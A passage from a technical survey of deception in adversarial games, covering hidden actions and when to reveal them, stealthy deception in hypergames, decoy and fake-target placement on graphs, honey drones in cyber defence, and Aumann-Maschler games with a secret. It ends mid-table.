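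The researchers tried this on a network of 25 nodes with one hidden sensor, and on a 6-by-6 grid, modelled on the Mario Bros. video game, with two hidden sensors. Querying either one reveals both. The table gives the number of starting positions from which the agent wins with probability one. The figure in brackets is the share of uncertain starting positions, where success was possible but not guaranteed, that hiding turned into wins.

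| Situation | Network | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary knows every sensor | 9 | 6 |
| Hidden, no delay | 9 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| Hidden, delay of 1 | 12 (25%) | 8 (10.5%) |
| Hidden, delay of 2 | 12 (25%) | 12 (31.5%) |
| Hidden, delay of 3 | 15 (50%) | 14 (42.1%) |

When there was no delay between the adversary discovering the sensor and being able to attack it, hiding the action gained nothing in either test, since she could jam the sensor as soon as the agent queried it. The benefit comes from the rounds during that delay.

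Cell 21 of the grid shows why a longer delay helps. An agent that starts there may need the hidden sensor once to find out where it has landed, and again if it has landed in cell 15, because its next move could leave it in either of two cells that require different actions. Both queries succeed if the delay is two rounds, but the adversary can jam the second if the delay is only one. An agent that expected a delay of two when the real delay was one could reveal its sensor at cell 21 and then have to guess two moves later, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the agent knows the delay τ.

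### What depends on taking turns

Monotonicity holds in concurrent games as well as turn-based ones. Adding actions to X cannot shrink the agent's winning region, because every strategy that uses only the actions in X remains available.

The problem is the claim that the adversary has a single safe move at every position outside Win(A). When both players move at once, the move that would stop the agent may depend on the move the agent is making. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that, in a concurrent game, an adversary may have to randomise to prevent a sure win.

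The theorem about sure winning is false for simultaneous moves. In the left-or-right snowball game, if player 2 thinks that player 1 can throw only at the left window, she stands behind the right window because it looks safe, and he hits her with his first throw. If she knew about both throws, his win would be almost sure but not sure. Secrecy has a larger effect in the hidden-route example, where it turns a ⅔ chance of winning into a certain win.

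Part of the theorem still holds. If at each position the adversary has a move that stops the agent whatever the agent does at the same time, she sees those moves as safe under any X, and hidden actions cannot give the agent a sure win. The theorem can fail only from positions where neither player can be sure of winning. Turn-based games without chance have no such positions, even for much more general goals than reaching a target, as *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021) recounts.

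Some concurrent games also behave like turn-based ones. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) describes this equivalence for games in which every round is *determined*, meaning that for any set of outcomes, either one player has an action that forces the result into the set or the other has an action that keeps it out. If every round of the true game is determined and there are no chance moves, the adversary again has a single safe move at each position outside Win(A), and the proof still holds. A round of left-or-right is not determined, because neither player has an action that settles whether the snowball hits.

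Turn-based games are a special case of concurrent games, so the four-state example still shows that hiding an action can add almost-sure wins. But the algorithm and its proof require a fixed set of apparently safe moves, each with a probability that does not shrink toward zero. In a concurrent game, the adversary may have good reason to let her probabilities shrink this way. In hide-or-run, where player 2 has one snowball, she can prevent the runner from having an almost-sure win only if she might throw in any round and might also never throw. She can do this by throwing with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that preventing an almost-sure win can require infinite memory. Shi and colleagues, who study hidden actions in concurrent games, measure the agent's probability of success instead.

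The results for hidden sensors also depend on the order of moves, because the adversary sees each query before she decides what to jam. If she had to decide at the same time as the agent, she could not jam a sensor she did not know about on its first use. In the example with s₂ and s₃, hiding B would then let the agent win even with no reaction delay.

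## Choosing when to reveal a hidden action

A hidden action stops being a surprise once the adversary recognises it, so the agent should save it for when surprise helps most. Shi and colleagues studied this choice in concurrent games where the agent has some chance of winning but cannot be sure of it. The agent tries to reach its target, F₁, before the adversary reaches hers, F₂. The agent sees the whole play, while the adversary sees only the states and her own moves.

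### Three phases after the switch

Let G be the true game and G² the game the adversary thinks she is playing, which lacks the hidden actions. Each game has its own equilibrium, so there are four strategies to track.

| | Agent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of G², without the hidden actions | π₁² | π₂² |
| Equilibrium of G, with the hidden actions | π₁ | π₂ |

At first, both players follow the equilibrium of G². At some time t, the agent switches from π₁² to π₁. What the adversary does next depends on how much she has worked out:

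1. *Undetected*: for k₁ rounds she notices nothing and continues to play π₂².
2. *Detected but not understood*: for the next k₂ rounds she knows that her picture of the game is wrong, but not what is missing from it. Shi and colleagues make no prediction about this phase.
3. *Understood*: she knows the true game and plays π₂.

The second phase arises because the adversary can notice odd behaviour without seeing its cause. An agent that keeps turning up in unlikely places might have a new action or a different goal. The adversary may never reach the third phase, because she cannot see the agent's actions. Udupa and colleagues did not need a second phase for hidden sensors, because the adversary learns from a query both that her model is wrong and which sensor it left out.

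An agent can switch strategies, have the switch detected and first use its hidden action all at different times. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the agent can pass through a cell that the adversary believes is a wall. The adversary heads for the top row, where she would have the best chance of intercepting an agent that had to go around the wall. The agent heads for the bottom corridor instead. This means it has switched strategies on its first move, and the adversary can tell immediately that something is wrong, but the agent uses the hidden action only when it reaches the false wall.

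### The value of deception

Shi and colleagues limit the agent to *one-time switching strategies*. The agent follows π₁² up to some point, which may depend on how the play has gone, and π₁ from then on. If πˢʷ is such a strategy, its *value of deception* is

VoD(πˢʷ) = min over π̃₂ of u₁(s₀, πˢʷ, π̃₂) − u₁(s₀, π₁, π₂).

Here u₁ is the agent's payoff and s₀ is the starting state. The minimum is over every adversary strategy π̃₂ that matches the predictions for the first and third phases, with any behavior allowed in the second. The last term is the payoff the agent would get if it told the adversary about the hidden actions before play began.

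This comparison is demanding because a hidden action can be useful even when the adversary knows about it. In the hidden-route example, the third route raises the agent's chance of success from ½ to ⅔ against a guard who knows about it, so only the further rise to 1 counts towards the value of deception.

If the game is zero-sum, the best value of deception is never negative, because the agent can switch to π₁ in the first round and earn at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the adversary does. Waiting is riskier, because π₁² guarantees only the agent's equilibrium payoff in G², which may be lower. If the adversary secretly knew about the hidden action, an agent that waited could do worse than one that had been open about it, but it would still do at least as well as an agent without the hidden action.

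### Planning the switch

To choose when to reveal the hidden action, the agent has to predict how long the first phase will last. Shi and colleagues assume that the adversary runs the CUSUM detector described earlier, comparing π₁² with π₁. The planning problem then has states (s, φ, b), where s is the position in the game, φ is the adversary's suspicion score, and b records whether the agent has switched yet. Before the switch, the agent decides each round whether to stay with π₁² or change to π₁, and afterwards it has no decisions left. The adversary plays π₂² throughout, and the process stops when any one of three conditions is met.

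| What ends the process | Agent's reward |
|---|---|
| The play reaches a position from which the agent can win G with probability one | 1 |
| The play reaches a position from which the adversary can win G with probability one | −1 |
| The suspicion score passes the threshold | u₁(s, π₁, π₂), the agent's equilibrium payoff from that position |

The paper calls this a semi-Markov decision process because the agent chooses between whole strategies rather than single actions.

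The model also assumes that the adversary suspects nothing while the agent follows π₁², so the score stays at zero until the switch. The best time to switch therefore depends only on the position. Let W(s) be the expected reward for switching at s. Leaving out discounting, the best expected reward before the switch satisfies

V(s) = max{ W(s), Σ Pr(s′ | s, π₁², π₂²) · V(s′) }, summed over next positions s′.

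Choosing when to reveal a hidden action is an *optimal stopping problem*, in which the only decision is when to stop waiting. For example, suppose that switching to the hidden action now would earn 0.4, and that one more round of ordinary play is equally likely to lead to a position where switching earns 0.9 or one where it earns 0.1. The agent should wait, because waiting earns at least 0.5 on average.

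With a real CUSUM detector, the score would sometimes rise by chance before the switch, and the agent might do better to wait until it fell back. The model leaves this out and uses the score only to estimate how much time the agent will have after switching.

### Why the plan gives a lower bound

Let π† be the plan that solves this problem and π* the best one-time switching strategy. The theorem in the paper states that VoD(π†) ≤ VoD(π*). That follows immediately from the definition of π*, since π† is also a one-time switching strategy. The more useful result is in the proof, which aims to show that

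V(s₀) − u₁(s₀, π₁, π₂) ≤ VoD(π†).

The agent can calculate the left-hand side before play begins, so it knows in advance a gain that it can count on if the model of the first phase is right. The proof goes through the ways the process can end and compares the reward with what the agent would really earn:

- *The agent reaches a winning position undetected.* It can win from there with probability one, so a reward of 1 is correct.
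- *The play reaches a winning position for the adversary before she detects the switch.* The reward is −1, but the agent may do better. Every position that wins for her in G also wins for her in G², but the strategy she uses is the one for G². It may give the agent a chance to escape with a hidden action.
- *The adversary detects the switch.* The reward assumes that she understands everything at once and plays π₂. In a zero-sum game, π₂ is her best reply to π₁, so anything else she does in the second phase leaves the agent with at least as much.
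- *The play never ends.* The reward and the real payoff are both zero.

Shi and colleagues use the third case to handle the phase they cannot predict. The agent doesn't need to know what a confused adversary will do, because that adversary can't hurt the agent more than a fully informed one could.

The bound still depends on the detector. An adversary who notices the switch sooner than the model predicts cuts the first phase short, which may lower the agent's payoff. The modelled adversary is unusually well informed because she knows what to look for, but an adversary who knows less could still react faster if her threshold were lower.

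### The reward for losing

The reward of −1 does not match the paper's definition of utility, in which a player earns 1, possibly discounted, for reaching a position from which it wins with probability one, and 0 otherwise. A losing agent should therefore get 0. This step of the proof is still valid because −1 is lower than 0, but using −1 makes the bound looser than necessary.

It can also lead the agent to switch at the wrong time. Suppose switching now would win 60% of the time and lose the other 40%, with no risk of detection. In the planning problem, this is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If waiting instead leads to a position where the adversary detects the switch and the agent's equilibrium payoff is 0.3, the agent will plan to wait, although switching now would win twice as often.

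The detection step has a more serious problem, because it requires a zero-sum game. When each player's payoff is a discounted 0 or 1, delay can hurt both players. Suppose the equilibrium after detection is worth 0.5 to the agent and the discount factor is 0.9. If the adversary can stall for ten rounds first, the agent's payoff falls to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17. She wouldn't stall in equilibrium, because it reduces her own payoff too. But the value of deception takes the worst case over everything she might do in the second phase, including stalling, so the true worst case can be lower than the reward in the planning problem.

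Both problems disappear if the agent receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the play never ends, and the adversary receives the negative of each amount. The game is then zero-sum, the reward of −1 is consistent with the utility, and the detection step holds. However, the payoff becomes the agent's probability of winning minus its probability of losing, rather than its probability of winning alone.

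### The soccer game

Shi and colleagues tested the method on a soccer game played on a grid of three rows and five columns. One of the two players starts with the ball, and both move at the same time, one cell up, down, left or right. If they move into the same cell, each gets the ball with probability ½. A player wins by carrying the ball to the opponent's end. The adversary doesn't know that the agent can also jump two cells down in a single move.

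The value of deception ranges from 0 to about 72 percentage points of winning probability, depending on where the players start and who has the ball. It tends to be higher when the adversary starts with the ball. This makes sense because the goals are at the left and right ends, so jumping down brings the agent no closer to scoring but can help it intercept her.

In one position, the adversary has the ball and, in the game she perceives, can win with probability one by moving left, so she does. The agent jumps down two cells into the cell she is entering and takes the ball from her half the time. She would never move left if she knew about the jump, and she cannot react to it because both players move at once.

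According to Shi and colleagues, the jump raises the agent's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, compared with certain defeat without it. The value of deception instead compares the agent's chance of winning with its chance against an informed adversary. Such an adversary could not be sure of winning from this position, so the value of deception here may be less than 50 points.

A second plan, computed for an adversary who notices the switch immediately, provides a baseline for measuring how much the agent gains from slow detection. Slow detection added as much as 47 points to the value of deception from some starting positions and nothing from others. The 47 and the 72 may come from different starting positions, so subtracting 47 from 72 would not show how much surprise is worth without a delay.

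The agent may be wrong about the adversary's threshold. Its plan assumes a threshold of 2, and the table shows how much lower the plan's value is under other thresholds, at the starting position where the difference is greatest.

| Adversary's real threshold | Value if the threshold were 2 | Largest loss | Loss as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6 | 2.2 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 94.0 | 3.5 | 3.8% |
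| 8 | 94.0 | 3.5 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 94.0 | 3.4 | 3.6% |

Shi and colleagues put the loss at 2% to 5% and conclude that performance does not degrade much. But the last three rows are puzzling, because a higher threshold makes the adversary slower to notice the switch, which should help the agent or at least do no harm. The reward of −1 may be responsible. With a slower detector, more plays continue until the agent loses undetected and gets −1, whereas earlier detection would have ended the process with an equilibrium payoff of at least 0. In that case, the drop in performance would come from the scoring rather than from the agent winning less often.

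The test also doesn't measure how much better the agent could do with a plan made for a threshold of 12, because it uses the same plan against different detectors. And it changes only the threshold, while a real adversary might look for a different pattern of behaviour.

### What a single switch leaves out

In the hidden-route example, an agent limited to one-time switching gains nothing from deception. Its best option is to switch to π₁, which gets it through with probability ⅔, the same as against an informed guard. Because π₁ is designed for a guard who knows about H, it takes H only a third of the time, even when the guard doesn't know about it. Always taking H would get the agent past an unaware guard every time, a gain of ⅓ that the restriction rules out.

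The restriction limits the agent in other ways in longer games. Before the switch, the agent has to play exactly as the adversary expects, so it can't move towards a position where the hidden action would be especially useful. After the switch, it can't return to π₁² to let her suspicion fade, which is how the agent in the left-right example avoided setting off the alarm. An agent with several hidden actions also can't plan to reveal one and keep the others hidden. The agent in the limited-attention model of Karabag and colleagues is more flexible, because it chooses its best reply to the adversary's current belief in every round.

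Limiting the agent to π₁ in the planning problem ensures that the adversary is looking for the strategy the agent will use, because the CUSUM detector tests only for π₁. An agent that could choose any action in each state (s, φ) could find behaviour that the detector misses, and its plan might then work only against an adversary that misses the same behaviour. The restriction would otherwise be easy to lift. The agent would fall back on π₁ once the score passed the threshold, the number of states would not increase, and in a zero-sum game the equilibrium payoff would still be a safe estimate of the payoff after detection.

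### Scheduling several deceptions

*Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) allows more than one switch. The agent defends a company network, and the adversary is an intruder who tries to get from the public web server to a critical asset in five steps. In each round, both players choose what kind of effort to make and how much. The agent keeps secret which deception technique it is using, if any. The technique may be basic, such as a misleading banner, or more sophisticated, such as fake data paths, and it affects how likely the intruder is to advance.

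The model has two levels. At the lower level, Yang and Zhu hold the technique fixed and compute an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the technique plays the part of the agent's type. At the upper level, the agent works backwards from the last round and decides in each situation whether to keep the current technique or switch:

value = max{ value of staying, value of switching to the best unused technique }.

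The agent has a limited number of switches and can use each technique only once, on the assumption that an intruder who has recognised a trick will not fall for it again. The upper-level state therefore includes the intruder's location and beliefs, the current technique, the number of switches left, and the techniques already used.

The agent earns up to 10 points per round, but only while the intruder's belief in the true technique is below a set threshold. At the end, it gains 100 points if she is still at the web server and loses 100 if she has reached the asset.

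When the intruder stays in the network for 20 rounds, the agent's expected total is negative if it never switches techniques, whichever one it uses. One well-timed switch makes the total positive, and a second raises it further. Yang and Zhu compare this to Parrondo's paradox, in which a player wins by alternating between games that would each lose money if played alone. They also simulated a ten-round intrusion 200 times for each strategy.

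| Strategy | Runs in which the agent's total was negative |
|---|---|
| No deception | All |
| Basic technique throughout | More than half |
| Sophisticated technique throughout | More than a quarter |
| Best schedule with two switches | None |

The timing of switches mattered as well as their number. With one switch, the best schedule introduced the sophisticated technique in round 1 or 2, and later switches did worse. With two switches, the optimal schedule did better than switching at regular intervals. *When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the model, reports that well-timed switching makes the intruder 25% to 50% less likely to compromise the asset than if the agent never switched.

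Some of this advantage is built into the model. An extra switch can't reduce the calculated value, since the agent is free not to use it. The agent also earns points only while the intruder is unsure of the technique, so switching to one she doesn't recognise lets the agent earn points again.

The most important assumption is that the intruder does not expect any switches. She treats the technique as fixed, both in her equilibrium strategy and when she applies Bayes' rule. Evidence she gathered about the old technique therefore makes her slower to recognise the new one, just as the Bayesian adversary in the earlier left-right example was slow to catch an agent that changed its behaviour partway. An intruder who expected switches would give less weight to old evidence, which might reduce the agent's advantage. In Yang and Zhu's tests of less rational intruders, the agent earned more against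 one whose beliefs moved only halfway towards what Bayes' rule required, and more still against one who ignored her prior beliefs and relied on the latest evidence.

An adversary may also know from the start what the agent could be hiding. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026), two players move continuously, and the agent has one of two types, such as fast or slow. The adversary knows the probability of each type. To hide its type, the agent has to move in a way that both types would, so a fast agent can't use its full speed. Once the two types would move differently, the adversary knows which one it faces, and both players then follow their equilibrium strategies for the complete-information game.

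The agent decides when to reveal its type by choosing a single *revelation time*. If it reveals its type too early, it gives up a secret that is still useful. If it waits too long, it has little time left to use its real abilities. In a pursuit example where the players' relative advantages changed over time, Milzman and Maity found that the best revelation times fell between the start and the end of the game. Unlike the soccer player, their agent sets this time in advance, so it can't wait for a favourable position. It also chooses its plan before learning its own type, and once it knows the type, it may no longer want to pretend for as long as planned.

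## Deceiving without contradicting what the adversary believes

An agent that reveals a hidden action has to win before the adversary can respond. The agent can avoid this time limit by not surprising her until she can no longer stop it. *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2011) and *Stealthy Deception in Hypergames Under Informational Asymmetry* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2014) study this idea in hypergames where the agent, or "deceiver", knows more than the adversary, or "mark". They use a graph called an H-digraph to track how the mark's perception changes over repeated play. A stealthy agent takes only actions that fit this perception.

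The mark can detect an inconsistency by comparing what she sees with what a rational player would do in her perceptual game. Suppose the mark is a guard who thinks that only the exit behind R is useful to the agent. If the agent takes L, she has a reason to revise her game, because a rational player in that game wouldn't take L. As long as she sees only moves that fit her game, such as R, she keeps it and keeps making the mistakes that follow from it. Stealthy deception is possible only if those mistakes are enough for the agent to win.

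### When the adversary misreads the goal

For turn-based games on graphs, Kulkarni and colleagues turned this idea into an exact test in *Deceptive Labeling*. The adversary in that paper knows the map and the agent's task, but is wrong about which positions complete it. She considers a player's action rational in either of two cases:

- The player is winning, in her view, and the action keeps it winning.
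- The player has already lost, in her view, in which case any action will do.

Stealth therefore restricts the agent only where the adversary thinks the agent is winning. Once every move that is irrational in her perceptual game is deleted, a stealthy sure win exists exactly when the agent can force the play into its true winning region, where it would win even if she knew everything. The planner has to track both the agent's actual progress through the task and its progress as the adversary sees it.

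The paper's example has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The agent's goal is position 5, but the adversary thinks it is position 2. At position 4, the adversary can move to 3 or 5. Moving to 3 would stop the agent, but she thinks it would let the agent step to 2 and win, so she moves to 5. The agent surely wins from positions 5, 6 and 7 without deception, and with stealthy deception it also surely wins from position 4.

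Here the only safe move looks like a losing one to the adversary, so her mistake can give the agent a sure win. This could not happen with hidden actions in a turn-based game, where every safe move also looks safe to her.

The example also shows that stealth can limit the agent's options. At position 3, the agent could move to 4, and an adversary who didn't react would then send it on to 5. But she expects it to move to 2, so moving to 4 would reveal that something is wrong, and the stealthy agent has to give up this route.

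If the adversary chooses at random among the moves she considers rational, the agent also wins with probability one from positions 0 and 1. At position 1, the adversary can move to 0 or 4, and she thinks both are safe. Play can return from 0 to 1 as often as necessary until she chooses 4.

### Finding the positions that decoys protect

In decoy games, the agent is a defender, and the adversary is an attacker trying to reach a target. Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives*, studied decoys that look like ordinary positions but catch her if she enters. They compute the defender's *deceptive winning region*, the set of positions from which it can surely catch her before she completes her task:

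1. Solve the attacker's perceptual game to find the positions from which she thinks she can surely win. The defender needs no decoys anywhere else.
2. Delete any move of hers that leaves this set, because she would consider it irrational.
3. Work backwards from the decoys, as in the algorithm for sure winning, to find every position from which the defender can force her into one.

The defender gives up nothing by being stealthy here. The attacker thinks the defender has already lost from every position in step 1, so none of the defender's moves there counts as irrational. This is a weak test of stealth, since a real attacker would probably expect even a losing defender to delay her, and might be suspicious if it didn't.

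The researchers ran the algorithm on a graph with 15 positions. The attacker has to reach n if she passes through f, o if she passes through g, and either one otherwise. The defender can put decoys at two of the sites j, k, l and m.

| Decoys | Protected positions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| j | j, f | 2 |
| k | k after f, k after g, f, g | 4 |
| l | l, h | 2 |
| m | m, i, e | 3 |
| k and m | All those protected by either | 7 |
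| k and l | All those protected by either, plus c and d | 8 |

Position k counts twice because the state also records whether the attacker came through f or g. Choosing decoys by how many new positions each protects on its own gives k and then m. From c the attacker can move to f, g or h, and from d to g or h. Together k and l cover all of those moves, though neither does alone. But recalculating the whole region after each placement gives k and l, the best pair.

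### Traps and fake targets

A defender can also advertise an ordinary position as a target. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls this a *fake target* and compares it with a *trap*, the kind of decoy used in 2020. For example, a defender can use a secretly patched software flaw as a trap and an imitation data server as a fake target.

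A trap leaves the attacker's perceptual game unchanged, so it catches her only if it is on the path she would have taken anyway. A fake target changes where she wants to go. In one example, she is at position s₅ and can move to s₂, which is one step from a real target, or to s₇, which is three steps from one. If s₇ is a trap, she moves to s₂ and wins. If s₇ is a fake target, she moves there and the defender catches her.

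This assumes that she always takes a shortest route, so each of her moves reduces the number of steps within which she can guarantee reaching a target. Against such an attacker, a fake target provably protects every position that a trap at the same site would protect, and sometimes more. If she instead chooses at random among all the moves she believes keep her winning, the two decoys are equally good, because a fake target inside her winning region changes which route is shortest but not which moves keep her winning.

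They also proved that decoys never protect more positions against the randomising attacker than against the shortest-route one. A random move might take the attacker to a real target. The adversary's randomising let the agent win with probability one when it hid an action or when she misread its goal, because she was guarding in those cases and the agent could wait for a single careless move that would make her lose.

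### Placing several decoys

The placement rule starts with the fake targets and places them one at a time. It puts each one in the free position that, together with the decoys already placed, protects the most positions. It then places the traps in the same way.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the rule on a 7-by-7 grid where a cat protects two pieces of cheese from a mouse. With 43 possible sites, placing two traps required solving 85 games instead of the 903 needed to check every pair. The first trap, next to one piece of cheese, protected 28% of the positions from which the mouse would otherwise have won. The second trap raised this to 50%.

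Choosing the best site at each step doesn't always produce the best set. They also tested random graphs with 150 positions and discuss four, chosen for their interesting results. On one of these, the decoys protected the following shares of the attacker's winning positions.

| Site | As traps | As fake targets |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| 101 | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| 22 and 80 | Not reported | 79.2% |
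| 101 and 74 | Not reported | 80.6% |

The rule puts the first fake target at 22 and the second at 80, so it misses the better pair, 101 and 74. On this graph it even did better with traps than with fake targets, although fake targets at the trap sites would have done at least as well.

Under certain conditions, the rule is guaranteed to protect at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% as many positions as the best placement. The standard condition is *submodularity*, or diminishing returns, meaning that a decoy never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Both decoy papers show that submodularity holds if decoys together protect only the positions they protect separately. The 15-position graph does not meet that condition, because k and l together also protect c and d, which neither protects alone.

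The 2024 paper extends the guarantee to *supermodular* objectives, where a decoy never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. But if the defender can use every position as a site, this extension covers only the trivial games in which each decoy protects only its own position. Filling all n sites protects n positions. Because returns never diminish, each decoy adds at least as many positions as it would alone, which is at least one, so each must add exactly one.

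If the defender can use only some sites, as in the 2020 example, the rule can do much worse than 63%. Suppose a decoy at site a protects two positions. A decoy at b or c alone protects only that site, but decoys at both also protect ten other positions. A defender with two decoys who follows the rule places one at a and the other at b or c, which protects three positions. Placing them at b and c would protect twelve.

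Both papers also state that decoys used together always protect at least as many positions as the sum of what each protects alone. This isn't true if the positions they protect overlap. On the 15-position graph, j protects two positions and k protects four, but together they protect only five because both protect f.

### What if she knows about the decoys?

Kulkarni and colleagues stop their analysis when the attacker realises she has been deceived, because her behaviour may then become hard to model. We can still ask how many positions the decoys would protect if she knew where every decoy was.

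Against a randomising attacker, the defender can protect at least as many positions when the attacker knows about the decoys. If the defender can catch her with probability one when she doesn't know about them, none of the moves she might make can lead to a real target, because she makes each of them with positive probability. Knowing about the decoys would only give her a reason to consider moves she had rejected, and those lead to positions from which the defender can keep her out forever. She could avoid being caught, but the decoys would still block her way to the targets, so her ignorance matters only if the defender wants to catch her. The same reasoning applies to the 2020 algorithm, so all eight positions protected by k and l would be safe from an attacker who knew about both decoys.

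The attacker's ignorance matters more if she takes the shortest route. In the example with a fake target at s₇, an attacker who knows about it still can't get past it from s₈ or s₉, but from s₅ she can go to s₂ and win. The 2024 paper's "value of deception" counts all of these positions, so it includes some that the defender would hold even without deception.

*Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that fits this argument. In a game with 259 states, the defender of a four-host network can suspend services as the attacker advances. One host is a decoy that the attacker mistakes for a target.

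| Attacker | States where the defender keeps her from the target | States where it can also lure her to the decoy | Defender wins from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the decoy | 187 | 116 | No |
| Misled, takes the shortest route | 191 | 134 | Yes |
| Misled, randomises | 187 | 130 | No |

Misleading the randomising attacker helps the defender lure her to the decoy, but not protect the target. Against the shortest-route attacker, deception protects only four more states, but one of them is the starting state.

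An attacker who suspects that there are decoys falls between these cases. She doesn't know which positions to avoid, so the defender has to model how likely she thinks each one is to be a decoy. This calls for a Bayesian game. She might also probe a position to find out. In the paper on mislabelled goals, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that if she could recognise a decoy by interacting with it, a stealthy agent would have to keep her away from it.

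### When both players move at once

All of these graph results are for turn-based games. Kulkarni and colleagues listed simultaneous moves as future work in both of their 2020 papers discussed here, and in 2024 they again proposed extending decoy placement to concurrent games.

One difficulty is deciding what contradicts the adversary's beliefs. In a turn-based game, a single irrational move is enough to contradict them. In a concurrent game, the adversary may expect the agent to randomise, so stealth also depends on how often the agent takes each action and how the adversary detects changes in behaviour.

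Strict stealth can also rule out a winning move in a concurrent game. This can't happen in a turn-based game without chance moves, because no action by the agent leads from outside its true winning region into it. In the hidden-route example, a strictly stealthy agent can't take H, because H doesn't exist in the guard's game. The agent gives up a certain win, even though the guard would see the move too late to respond. A rule for concurrent games should therefore allow surprises that the adversary sees too late to counter. Similarly, the agent of Shi and colleagues plays as the adversary expects until it switches strategies.

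Another approach drops the stealth requirement and lets the defender learn from experience. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) models a fleet of surveillance drones and an attacker on the ground who tries to overload them with traffic. Each round, the attacker chooses a range of signal strengths and attacks up to five drones within that range, while the defender chooses how strongly its drones transmit. Some of the drones are *honey drones*, decoys that transmit more strongly than the others to attract attacks.

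The defender scores each signal level with the formula from the hypergame normal form, which balances the predicted opponent against the worst case. The worst case gets less weight as the honey drones report more attacks. The scores determine how often the defender tries each level at the start of reinforcement learning, a method that improves a strategy by trial and error. After two training runs, the combined method played much like the hypergame strategy, while a learner without the scores still chose almost uniformly at random.

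Wan and colleagues simulated 15 mission drones and 5 honey drones surveying an area of 25 cells, with 100 runs per scenario. They compared the combined method with an intrusion detector, ContainerDrone (a system that limits the computing power an attack can use up), honey drones with a fixed signal, and no defence. They also tested the hypergame and learning components separately.

The combined method completed up to twice as much of the mission as the defences without honey drones, and over 95% of the mission against an attacker with a fixed strategy. After about 60 training runs, it kept at least as many drones working as learning alone. Learning alone did at least as well as the hypergame strategy alone, which did at least as well as the fixed signal. ContainerDrone used the most energy because it protected drones by stopping their work, which left them hovering until time ran out.

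Deception may not account for the whole improvement. The honey drones also relay messages, which helps keep the fleet connected, so comparing fleets with and without them doesn't isolate the effect of attracting attacks. Adding honey drones with a fixed signal already worked well.

The simulation lets the attacker detect deception, but detection only changes how much weight she gives to the worst case when she uses the hypergame formula. She can't rule out a honey drone as a target even after recognising it. An attacker who learns from experience could still discover that attacking the strongest signals does little damage and switch to weaker ones. The hypergame attacker did the most harm to the mission. The researchers have not tested the method on physical drones, and they warn that the strategies it learned would not transfer directly to them.

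## How much to reveal to an adversary who expects deception

A stealthy agent relies on an adversary who never considers whether it is trying to mislead her. A more wary adversary knows that the agent has a secret, knows the probability of each possible secret, and expects the agent to use it as well as possible. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much a secret is worth against such an adversary in repeated games where both players move simultaneously. Depending on the game, the agent should hide its secret, reveal it fully, or reveal part of it.

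### A secret that the agent's moves give away

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out their model:

1. Chance picks one of several payoff matrices, called *states*, with probabilities that both players know. Only the agent learns which one.
2. In each round, the agent picks a row and the adversary picks a column at the same time. The agent earns the entry in the true matrix, and the adversary loses that amount.
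3. Both players see the row and column, but the adversary doesn't see the payoff. They then play the same matrix again.

The state corresponds to the agent's type, and the agent wants to maximize its average payoff over a very long game. With two states, A and B, p is the adversary's initial probability that the state is A.

If the agent ignores its secret, the adversary learns nothing from its moves, and the players are in effect repeatedly playing the average matrix pA + (1 − p)B, whose value is u(p). If the agent uses its secret, its moves start to reveal the state. The table gives three examples from Aumann and Maschler, with matrices written row by row.

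| Game | State A | State B | u(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful exit | [1, 0], [0, 0] | [0, 0], [0, 1] | p(1 − p) |
| Safe route | [0, 0], [0, −1] | [−1, 0], [0, 0] | −p(1 − p) |
| Three columns | [4, 0, 2], [4, 0, −2] | [0, 4, −2], [0, 4, 2] | 1 at p = ¼ and ¾, 0 at p = 0, ½ and 1, with straight lines between |

We can read the useful-exit game as the two-route game with a secret, namely which exit is useful to the agent. The useful exit is behind L in state A and behind R in state B. At p = ½, an agent that always heads for the useful exit gets through half the time in the first round. The guard then knows which exit matters and covers it from then on, so the agent's long-run average is zero. An agent that tosses a coin each round, regardless of which exit is useful, gets through a quarter of the time for as long as the game lasts. No strategy does better in the long run, so the agent should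 hide its secret, even though it wastes half its moves on the useless exit.

In the safe-route game, one route is always safe (L in state A, R in state B). The agent loses 1 if it takes the other route while the guard is covering it. It should take the safe route every time. This reveals the state to the guard, but she can't use the information. An agent that tried to hide the state would lose ¼ per round on average.

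In the three-column game at p = ½, the agent can guarantee only 0 by either hiding its secret or fully revealing it. If it ignores its secret, the players face the average matrix, whose rows are both [2, 2, 0], and the adversary can hold the agent to 0 with column 3. If it reveals the state, she can hold it to 0 with column 2 in state A or column 1 in state B. But the agent can guarantee 1 by revealing part of what it knows. In state A it chooses row 1 with probability ¾ and row 2 with probability ¼, and in state B it does the reverse. It then plays the chosen row forever.

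An adversary who sees row 1 believes in state A with probability ¾. Her columns then cost her, on average,

- column 1: ¾ · 4 + ¼ · 0 = 3
- column 2: ¾ · 0 + ¼ · 4 = 1
- column 3: ¾ · 2 + ¼ · (−2) = 1.

After row 2, her belief is ¼ and the costs are 1, 3 and 1. Column 3 works well for her when she has no idea of the state, and columns 1 and 2 work well when she is sure of it, so the agent keeps her belief between those extremes.

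The next table compares the agent's payoffs at p = ½ under different assumptions.

| Game | Adversary knows the state | Agent never uses its secret | Agent's best long-run average | Adversary can't see the agent's moves |
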